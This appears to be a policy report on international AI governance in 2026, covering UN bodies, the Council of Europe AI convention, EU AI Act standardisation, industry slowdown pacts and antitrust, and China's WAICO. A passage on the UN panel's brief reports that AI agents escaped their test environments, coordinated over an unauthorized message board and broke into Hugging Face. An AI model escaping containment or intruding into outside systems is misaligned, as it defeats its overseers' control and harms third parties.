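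The votes are weaker evidence than they look. In the November session the United States also opposed a draft on trade and one on sand and dust storms, the latter because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. A government that votes against so many UN texts may object to the UN's authority in general. In February almost no other country voted with the United States, so there was hardly a coalition, and the United States failed to stop the panel.

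American officials openly oppose what the new bodies might become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This objection is more coherent than the charge that a panel without powers would "regulate or stifle" technology. Governments often base rules on the findings of scientific bodies, so a state that wants no UN rules has reason to oppose the panel itself. The United States favors cooperation among "like-minded nations" instead.

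The United States therefore seems to be trying to prevent future UN oversight of AI, but so far it has not blocked any existing oversight.

### Is the majority seeking influence over technology it does not own?

Many states in the majority want more than information. In February China urged the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a "core issue". In July 2024, 140 countries had already supported a Chinese resolution calling for wider access to AI for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The Russian draft repeated this demand and added the attack on monopolies.

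These states are not necessarily abusing the UN. Oversight comes from outsiders by definition, so the fact that they don't own the technology is not an argument against their overseeing it. Cuba told the committee that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting the rules that govern AI, and people who live with a technology's effects have a claim to such a role even if they didn't build it.

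The critics' argument about access is stronger. A government that wants cheaper or wider access to AI may have no interest in slowing or inspecting the most powerful models, and could oppose limits that made them harder to obtain. The vote for the Russian draft therefore does not show how many of the 79 would support strict oversight.

Developing countries also did not vote as a bloc. Brazil, India and China supported the draft, but the Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so over 50 of them must have abstained, opposed it or stayed away. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Russia used majority voting to advance a text that suited it, days after it had used the consensus rule in Geneva to stop negotiations that most states wanted. This shows that Russia chose its arguments to fit the voting rule, but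 it is weak evidence that the other 78 supporters were following Russia's plan.

### What the two bodies have done, and what votes cannot obtain

The panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In September it published a thematic brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. According to the Center on International Cooperation, an institute at New York University, the brief described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

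The panel could describe the incident because OpenAI and outside investigators had published reports on it in August. For now, the panel has no right to demand a company's private records, access to its unreleased models, or the data it uses to train and test models. It can still make public evidence more useful to governments that lack their own experts.

The Dialogue has produced less. After months of consultations, it met for two days in Geneva in July, and its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September. The summary identified areas of broad agreement, and protecting children was a recurring theme, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary does not bind any government. The next co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, a harder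 task when every UN member takes part.

A larger majority would not let the Assembly compel states to act. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, the United Nations reported. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine, and the resolution does not bind them. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States can veto them.

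Funding also limits the panel. Members had left a record $1.57 billion of the UN's regular budget unpaid by the end of 2025, according to *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (United Nations, 2026), and the Secretary-General warned that cash could run out by July. The 2026 budget had already been cut by about 15%, which the United States praised as a return "to basics", according to *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (United Nations). These problems affect the whole UN and do not show that anyone tried to deprive the panel of funds.

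Still, the Assembly has little leverage over a state that refuses to pay. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions. This is a mild penalty for a state that expects to be outvoted. The second Dialogue is due to open in New York on 3 May 2027, and poorer governments will need money to attend.

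## The Council of Europe's AI convention: narrowing the rules during drafting

In March 2024, negotiators at the Council of Europe finished the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty sets rules for governments' own use of AI but lets each government decide whether to apply the same rules to private companies. This choice was the main concession in the treaty, and the United States obtained it without having a vote in the Council, although it lost in the General Assembly, where it does have one.

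The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. States outside Europe can join many of its treaties, including one on cybercrime, and its officials wanted them to join the AI convention too. This gave those states bargaining power, because the treaty would have been only regional without them.

### Who wrote the text

A preparatory committee studied the question from 2019 to 2021 and recommended a binding treaty. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, began work in 2022 under Thomas Schneider, a Swiss diplomat. Only the Council of Europe's 46 member states could vote. The Council also lists as participants five observer states (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States), six other non-member states (including Israel), and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. The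 EU also took part, but China, India and Russia did not.

In September 2022 the committee handed the drafting to a smaller group, which the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) limited to "potential Parties" to the convention. Since any state may join the treaty, the United States, Canada and Japan could help write the text even though they had no vote. The rule excluded campaign groups and companies, which can't join treaties.

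The official account, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), attributes the proposal only to "some Delegations". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation with observer status, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the United States made the proposal and that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the news site Euractiv, which reported that the Americans wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's sources were anonymous, but the ICC had little reason to invent the same story, so the proposal very probably came from the United States.

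It is less clear whether the committee agreed to the request in September. ICC and Euractiv both reported that it took no formal decision, and Euractiv's sources said the secretariat wrote one into the minutes under American pressure. However, the list of decisions is dated the last day of the meeting and already includes the drafting group. This makes it less likely that the decision was added later, although delegates may not have noticed what they were adopting.

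In January 2023, the committee upheld the decision to exclude NGOs from the drafting group. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for that session, AlgorithmWatch and several other organizations asked to join the group or at least observe it, and four member states supported closer observation. ICC's observer recorded that Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the decision and that the other countries agreed. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, later complained that non-member states had excluded NGOs from the drafting. The idea did come from non-member states, but the members could have reversed the decision and chose not to.

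Governments also had ordinary reasons for closing the group. The fullest account is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on seven anonymous interviews, most of them with people who took part in the talks. Officials told him that a group of only states would work faster and speak more candidly, and that leaks had complicated the talks. The European Commission first favoured open drafting, but gave way when some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States. Still, the Council of Europe could have included civil society. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, it had recently done so when updating its data protection convention.

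Schneider tried to compensate by holding a plenary session before and after each drafting meeting, where outsiders could comment and propose wording. They had little time to do so, and they could not consult their own members about the group's documents because these were confidential. They still won a few points, including a requirement that states assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

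### Private companies

Accounts of the first text, the 2022 "zero draft", differ on whether it covered companies. Statewatch, which published it, describes rules only for AI systems that the public sector operates. But the official report mentions "additional requirements" for the public sector, which suggests that the other rules applied more widely. Some delegations also asked the committee to concentrate on public authorities, and they would have had little reason to ask if the draft already did so.

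By 2023 the negotiators were arguing over whether the convention should cover companies by default. The Commission wanted companies covered unless a state opted out, while the United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted them covered only if a state opted in. The talks reached a stalemate at the January 2024 plenary, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The same four countries and Israel were threatening not to sign.

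In the resulting Article 3, paragraph 1(a) applies the convention to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Under paragraph 1(b), a party must also address the risks from other private activity "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of the Convention". It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

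Suppose a retailer uses AI to sort job applications in a way that significantly affects applicants' rights. In a country that has chosen direct application, the government must ensure that applicants can get information about the system and complain to an authority. A country that has chosen other measures must still address the risk, but might rely on its existing labour law or on guidance to employers. If a public employment office hires a firm to run the same system on its behalf, the convention applies in both countries.

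Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, which is roughly right, although a party may not simply ignore companies. The second option is the weak point because it sets so few fixed requirements that outsiders would find it hard to show that a government had failed to meet them.

Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could set terms for federal agencies and their contractors but not for companies in general. American negotiators therefore said the United States could sign only if covering private companies was opt-in. The compromise also spared the United States the embarrassment of openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

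Companies seem to have done little in the negotiations. They wanted a treaty that fitted existing rules and added few burdens, and they saw early that they would probably get one. American firms expected no new duties from it, while firms operating in the EU would have to follow the EU's own AI Act anyway. Company attendance dropped after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. Companies may still have lobbied in national capitals, but the evidence suggests that governments, rather than companies, were responsible for the concession.

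### National security, defence and research

The United States took the opposite side on national security uses of AI. It wanted the convention to cover them, and the EU insisted on leaving them out.

The zero draft excluded military matters, such as national defence, and its official description mentions no wider security exemption. Under the final text, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these "are conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law". Civil society groups fought for that condition, which restates duties that states already had.

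EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had just secured a similar exemption from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The Americans argued that a convention covering security would keep out governments, such as China's, that were unwilling to limit surveillance and similar practices. If security were exempt, they said, such a government could join, claim the exemption and present itself as a defender of human rights. That is a good argument, but the Americans dropped it once it was clear that the EU would not change its position.

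The Council of Europe's founding statute puts national defence outside the organisation's work, so the exclusion of defence was there from the start and was not a concession to anyone in these talks. The convention therefore does not deal with military AI, and neither do the UN's new AI bodies.

Two other changes matter for the most advanced systems. The zero draft proposed definitions of practices that the convention might prohibit, including some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The final text lets national authorities decide whether to impose bans. The convention also leaves out research and development, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments generally feared that rules on research would hold back innovation. The exemption puts much of what a frontier developer does before releasing a model outside the convention,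 even in a country that applies it to companies.

### The argument for a weaker but wider treaty

Supporters of the compromise argued that a demanding treaty with few members would achieve less than a flexible one with many. The Commission, Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments accepted this. Schneider wrote that effective rules had to be "binding yet flexible", so that states with different legal systems could adopt them.

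The EU lost little by making the concession, because the AI Act would bind companies on its market whatever the convention required. The concession mainly hurts people in countries that join the convention but have no comparable law. For them, the convention might have been the main protection against companies' use of AI.

More than a dozen organisations signed a letter urging negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 published it as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*. AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe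 Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The critics are right that companies build and run most of the systems in question, but a stricter treaty would not have applied to American companies if the United States had stayed out. Whether the concession was justified therefore depends on whether the states that demanded it would go on to accept the remaining obligations.

### The Conference of the Parties

Once the convention is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties. The Conference will examine how far members are carrying out the treaty, make findings and recommendations, and hold public hearings. It can also discuss how to interpret the treaty and adopt protocols or amendments, so members could later add the obligations that negotiators left out.

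None of these powers would allow the Conference to inspect an AI system or penalise a government that ignored its recommendations. It will depend on what members disclose about their own compliance, and they have not yet decided how much to disclose. The first states to ratify will write the rules of procedure, and later members may find their influence hard to undo. Hoxtell notes that requiring disclosure could make the treaty more effective but might also deter new members, so the Conference could repeat the bargain between wide membership and strong obligations.

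Stronger enforcement would have to come from the domestic supervisory bodies that the convention requires each party to have, or from the European Court of Human Rights, which may use the treaty to interpret existing rights. The Court's judgments bind the Council of Europe's members, but not the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel.

### What the concession bought

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four ratifications, including three from members.

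The table shows the five states that threatened not to sign, followed by the three signatories that have declared how they will treat companies.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declared approach to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2024 | No | None |
| United Kingdom | September 2024 | No | None |
| Israel | September 2024 | No | None |
| Canada | February 2025 | No | None |
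| Japan | February 2025 | No | None |
| EU | September 2024 | May 2026 | Direct application, through the AI Act |
| Norway | September 2024 | No | Direct application |
| Ukraine | May 2025 | No | Other appropriate measures |

The concession worked in the narrow sense that all five holdouts signed. But signing does not oblige a state to apply the treaty, and none of the five has ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who also rescinded the executive order on which the Biden administration's position was partly based.

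The lack of ratifications does not prove that the five bargained in bad faith. Norway did not seek an exemption for companies, and it has not ratified either. A later American government could still ratify. It was also reasonable in March 2024 to expect that a treaty that included the United States would attract other countries. Uruguay has since signed, although nobody can tell whether it would have signed a stricter treaty.

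Even so, negotiators risked making the concession and getting no binding commitment in return, because it became part of the text as soon as they adopted it, while the states that demanded it could decide later whether to be bound. Limiting the flexible option to states that ratified by a set date would have reduced that risk, but the negotiators gave it to everyone. So far they have obtained the signatures they wanted, but none of the five has made a binding commitment.

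## Companies in standards committees and industry forums

The EU had less need for the Council of Europe's convention to cover companies because its own AI Act would bind them. But the Act states many of its requirements in general terms, and the details come from technical standards that companies' employees help to write. A company has no vote in the General Assembly or the Geneva weapons talks, but it can draft the text in a standards committee. Frontier developers have also formed a permanent association, and in September 2026 some of their leaders proposed coordinating how fast they develop AI.

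### How following a standard becomes complying with the law

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess who should get a loan. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data and arrange for human oversight. The Act does not specify how much bias a recruitment system may show, or how far a provider must reduce a risk before the remaining risk is "acceptable". In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in such details. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

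A standard written at the Commission's request becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Providers may use another method, but then they have to show that it satisfies the law, so most will follow the standard.

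Suppose a standard told companies to run five checks for bias and document the results. A company that ran all five would be presumed to comply, even if its system still rejected qualified women more often than men. A regulator could investigate, but would first have to overcome that presumption. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in this work, says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company can tick every box "and then the harm may still be there". Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own products, so the people who choose the five checks decide much of what oversight consists of.

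These standards matter less for frontier AI than for everyday products, because the Act deals with general-purpose models mainly through separate duties and a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting of that code, but model developers had workshops with them that other groups could not attend.

### Who sits and who votes

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in 2021. Individual experts draft the texts in five working groups and try to reach consensus. National delegations then make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each delegation gets its position from a "mirror committee" in its own country, which companies can join by paying the national body's membership fee. Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests receive EU money to take part but cannot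 vote.

JTC 21 publishes no membership list, and its participants are not allowed to reveal who else attended a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. It found 143 people. The last row of the table gives the remainder after subtracting the groups that Corporate Europe Observatory counted from that total.

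| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the members counted, the figure most press coverage repeated. The count is far from complete, since the Commission spoke of more than 200 experts and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives more than 300. If there were 300, industry's real share could be anywhere from 26%, counting only the 78 known business members, to 78%. Consultants surely have more to gain from advertising their membership than civil servants do, which may have biased the count, though the campaigners saw no reason to suspect this. But the Commission acknowledged in its reply to them that industry "still represents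 the majority of participants", so the main finding probably holds.

The industry majority does not show that a few technology giants control the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, which is about 13 people, or 9% of everyone on the list. The evidence that large firms have more influence than this comes from interviews. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make the same point, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts defend a comment by a colleague from the same company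 who represented another country. These accounts describe coordination rather than just shared interests, but nobody knows how often it happens.

Secrecy makes it hard to find out who the committee's members are and whose interests they represent. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after the campaigners complained that the European Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to disclose this information. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) had defended the process by pointing out that the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct lists transparency as a principle. That is a weak answer because the same code keeps participants' names confidential.

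### Expertise and national votes

The Commission's better argument is that the standards are highly technical and writing them requires the knowledge of people who build the systems. The Commission also says that civil society has more experts here than in other areas of product safety. Even Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), a critic, sees some advantage in keeping technical details out of legislation.

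The voting rules in CEN and CENELEC also limit what companies can do. Only the national bodies vote, and a standard needs a qualified majority that takes account of countries' size. A Microsoft employee who heads a delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed. Anyone from a member country can comment in a public enquiry before the final decision, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The Commission left out a third European standards organisation, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

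National votes are less of a safeguard if the same companies have a lot of influence in the national committees. Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees, and two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Campaign groups and small firms often lack the money and time to help write them.

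By mid-2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 AI documents, most of them taken from their global counterparts, ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's newsletter. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, American companies pushed to use the standard for the AI Act's requirements on quality management. The Microsoft employee who had edited it at the global level was also the editor of the European item.

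ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit for the EU AI Act. The Act regulates products, while 42001 deals with an organisation's processes. ISO also treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profit. European experts objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what suited the Act. The Commission has since confirmed that 42001 does not align with the law. Supplying the first draft gave the companies an advantage, but they did not get the standard they wanted on this point.

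### Late standards and the postponed duties

The Commission wanted the standards finished in 2025, which would have given companies time to prepare before most high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. JTC 21 fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties and gave the missing standards as a main reason. An amending law took effect in July 2026, days before the original deadline. It delayed most of the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

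The EU's legislators chose to postpone the duties when the standards were late. Without that decision, the duties would have begun on time under the Act, and companies would have had to prove compliance without the presumption of conformity. The Commission also had the power to write temporary specifications of its own.

Some people in the committee suspect that large technology companies dragged out the work because they prefer global standards. The fight over 42001 did delay the quality management standard by more than a year. Companies also had a motive to delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

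But most of the delay has a simpler explanation, which is that the drafters lacked capacity. Standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to ITU, and the drafters had no final version of the Act until mid-2024. A normal schedule starting then would have ended between early 2026 and mid-2027, too late for companies to prepare for August 2026. The drafters also had to turn fundamental rights into product requirements, which no European standards committee had done before. The quality management standard, which companies supposedly stalled, was the first of the AI Act standards to reach public enquiry. Companies that wanted more time could simply make use of the delay.

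The committee's remedy may shift influence further towards large firms. Its new calendar sets strict time limits for resolving comments, which a company with full-time standards staff can meet more easily than a trade union with one expert.

### Chinese surveillance standards at the ITU

A state can also benefit when its companies write standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has nearly 200 member states and admits companies as paying members that can submit drafts. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that ZTE, Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. The worry was that Chinese suppliers whose products already met the standards would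 then have an advantage, and that governments could treat the surveillance uses described in the standards as normal.

The companies got part of what they wanted. ITU members have approved standards for "intelligent visual surveillance", but the fate of the facial recognition draft is less clear. ITU standards are voluntary, and none gives a product anything like the AI Act's presumption of conformity unless a government decides that it should. Little public evidence shows how closely Beijing directed the proposals. State ownership and a shared interest in exports would explain them even if Beijing gave no detailed instructions.

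### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum is a US non-profit association with its own staff. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. Representatives of the members make up the board, so existing members judge whether a competitor's commitment is strong enough. Companies that only use the models cannot join, and neither can people the models affect.

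The Forum has published reports on how to test models for dangerous capabilities and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million, partly with philanthropic money. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This work is useful, and a single company could not do it as well. It does not bind outsiders, and the Forum has no power to inspect its members.

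An industry forum could become more influential if governments copied its practices into law. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI companies could set safety standards that "preempt or constrain" government regulation. The harmonised standards show one way this could happen, since legislators who need technical detail will usually start from existing text.

### The calls to slow down together

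In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Opinion within the industry shifted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

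Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, then coordinate on the pace of development, and finally seek cooperation between countries. He thought some of the companies' safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The three were also planning an industry standards body, according to reports relayed in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, and Altman told employees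 that it could not depend on the US government to lead.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents and does not claim that the safety fears are false. The complaint treats an essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The weak point in this argument is that companies can praise the same idea in public, and even work together on safety, without agreeing to hold back a product. The companies' discussions at the time matter more than the essay.

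### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his new name for AI. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

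In an AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Its text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

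The promises do not include slowing down, and they leave a lot to each company. A firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A contract of that size gives Accenture a good reason to keep Anthropic happy, though it does not prove that Accenture will be lenient. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the separate promise of employee-like access excellent but finds that the companies have granted less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

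### Safety measure or cartel

A safety pause and a cartel solve the same problem for their members. Each company does best if the others hold back while it goes ahead, so none wants to hold back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies as facing this problem. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the companies' need for an agreement whether it is a safety pause or a cartel.

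An agreement between companies looks like a safety measure if it covers only the training or release of models that could be dangerous and someone outside the companies decides when the danger has passed. It looks like a cartel if it also covers prices, customers or ordinary improvements, or if the members can extend it whenever it suits them.

A rule's effect on new companies depends on its design. A pause on models beyond the present frontier restricts the leaders most and lets smaller rivals catch up, although it could then prevent those rivals from overtaking them. Fixed costs burden smaller companies more. If compulsory audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. The same package might include both kinds of rule, so Amodei's critics and defenders can each be right about part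 of it.

US law makes it risky to rely on good terms alone. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, explains that a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions, such as for joint research, give only partial protection.

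Even under the rule of reason, companies may not be able to defend an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had refused to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a slowdown by saying the race had become too dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

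In 1980 American steel producers misused a safety standard to keep out a rival product. They recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit for electrical wiring, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Many governments adopted the association's code as law, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this did not shield the steel producers from an antitrust suit. A European case is a closer precedent for an agreement among AI developers on the pace of development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers held back a safeguard, whereas AI developers propose to hold back capabilities until safeguards catch up. This difference is important, but the developers would need evidence that they are really doing what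 they propose.

Critics doubt the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, apparently more than Amodei's narrow waiver.

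An article in Lawfare argues for allowing AI companies to coordinate, because a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take and is also the one lawyers are most likely to advise against. Former officials reply that the law already allows the coordination companies need. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. This reply is convincing for the kind of information that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange, since the US authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. It is much less convincing for agreements on the pace of development, which the 2014 statement did not address.

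Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted the authorities to issue guidance or review specific plans in advance. This seems the best option, because the companies would have to describe their agreement to authorities that could reject it. Guidance or approval would also be easier to withdraw than a statute if the agreement turned out to exclude competitors.

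A lasting cartel of AI companies may be unlikely. Hoffman (2026) observes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. A pact among a few American companies would also leave out Chinese developers. But outsiders that kept developing AI would defeat a safety pause just as easily, which is why Amodei prefers a law that covers every US frontier company. He repeated this in a second essay on 30 November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

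He also announced that Anthropic would wait until January to begin the main training run for its next flagship, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company needed no waiver, since antitrust law does not stop a firm from slowing down on its own, but its competitors could use the delay to catch up.

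## WAICO and Pax Silica: two clubs, each led by one state

Governments have begun to form separate AI groups led by China and the United States. In July 2026 China and 28 other states signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The United States had launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group of governments that cooperate on the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. In each group one member is far ahead of most others in AI, so it matters whether the others could stop it from using the group for its own ends.

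### WAICO's members and powers

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of the month, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the founding membership at 38 in November.

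SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It names 37 states: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. India sent officials to the conference but is not on the list. A Chinese centre for scientific exchange estimates that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's land and population, but China alone accounts for well over a third of those people.

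The agreement gives WAICO a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities: helping countries develop AI skills, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these would let WAICO inspect an AI system or penalise a developer, so it could affect oversight only indirectly, through the standards it promotes or the positions its members take elsewhere.

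WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. In November, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, and Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the Russian decree took effect and as the date for the agreement itself. That date probably applies only to the decree, because Russia's foreign ministry still had to notify China, which keeps the official record of acceptances.

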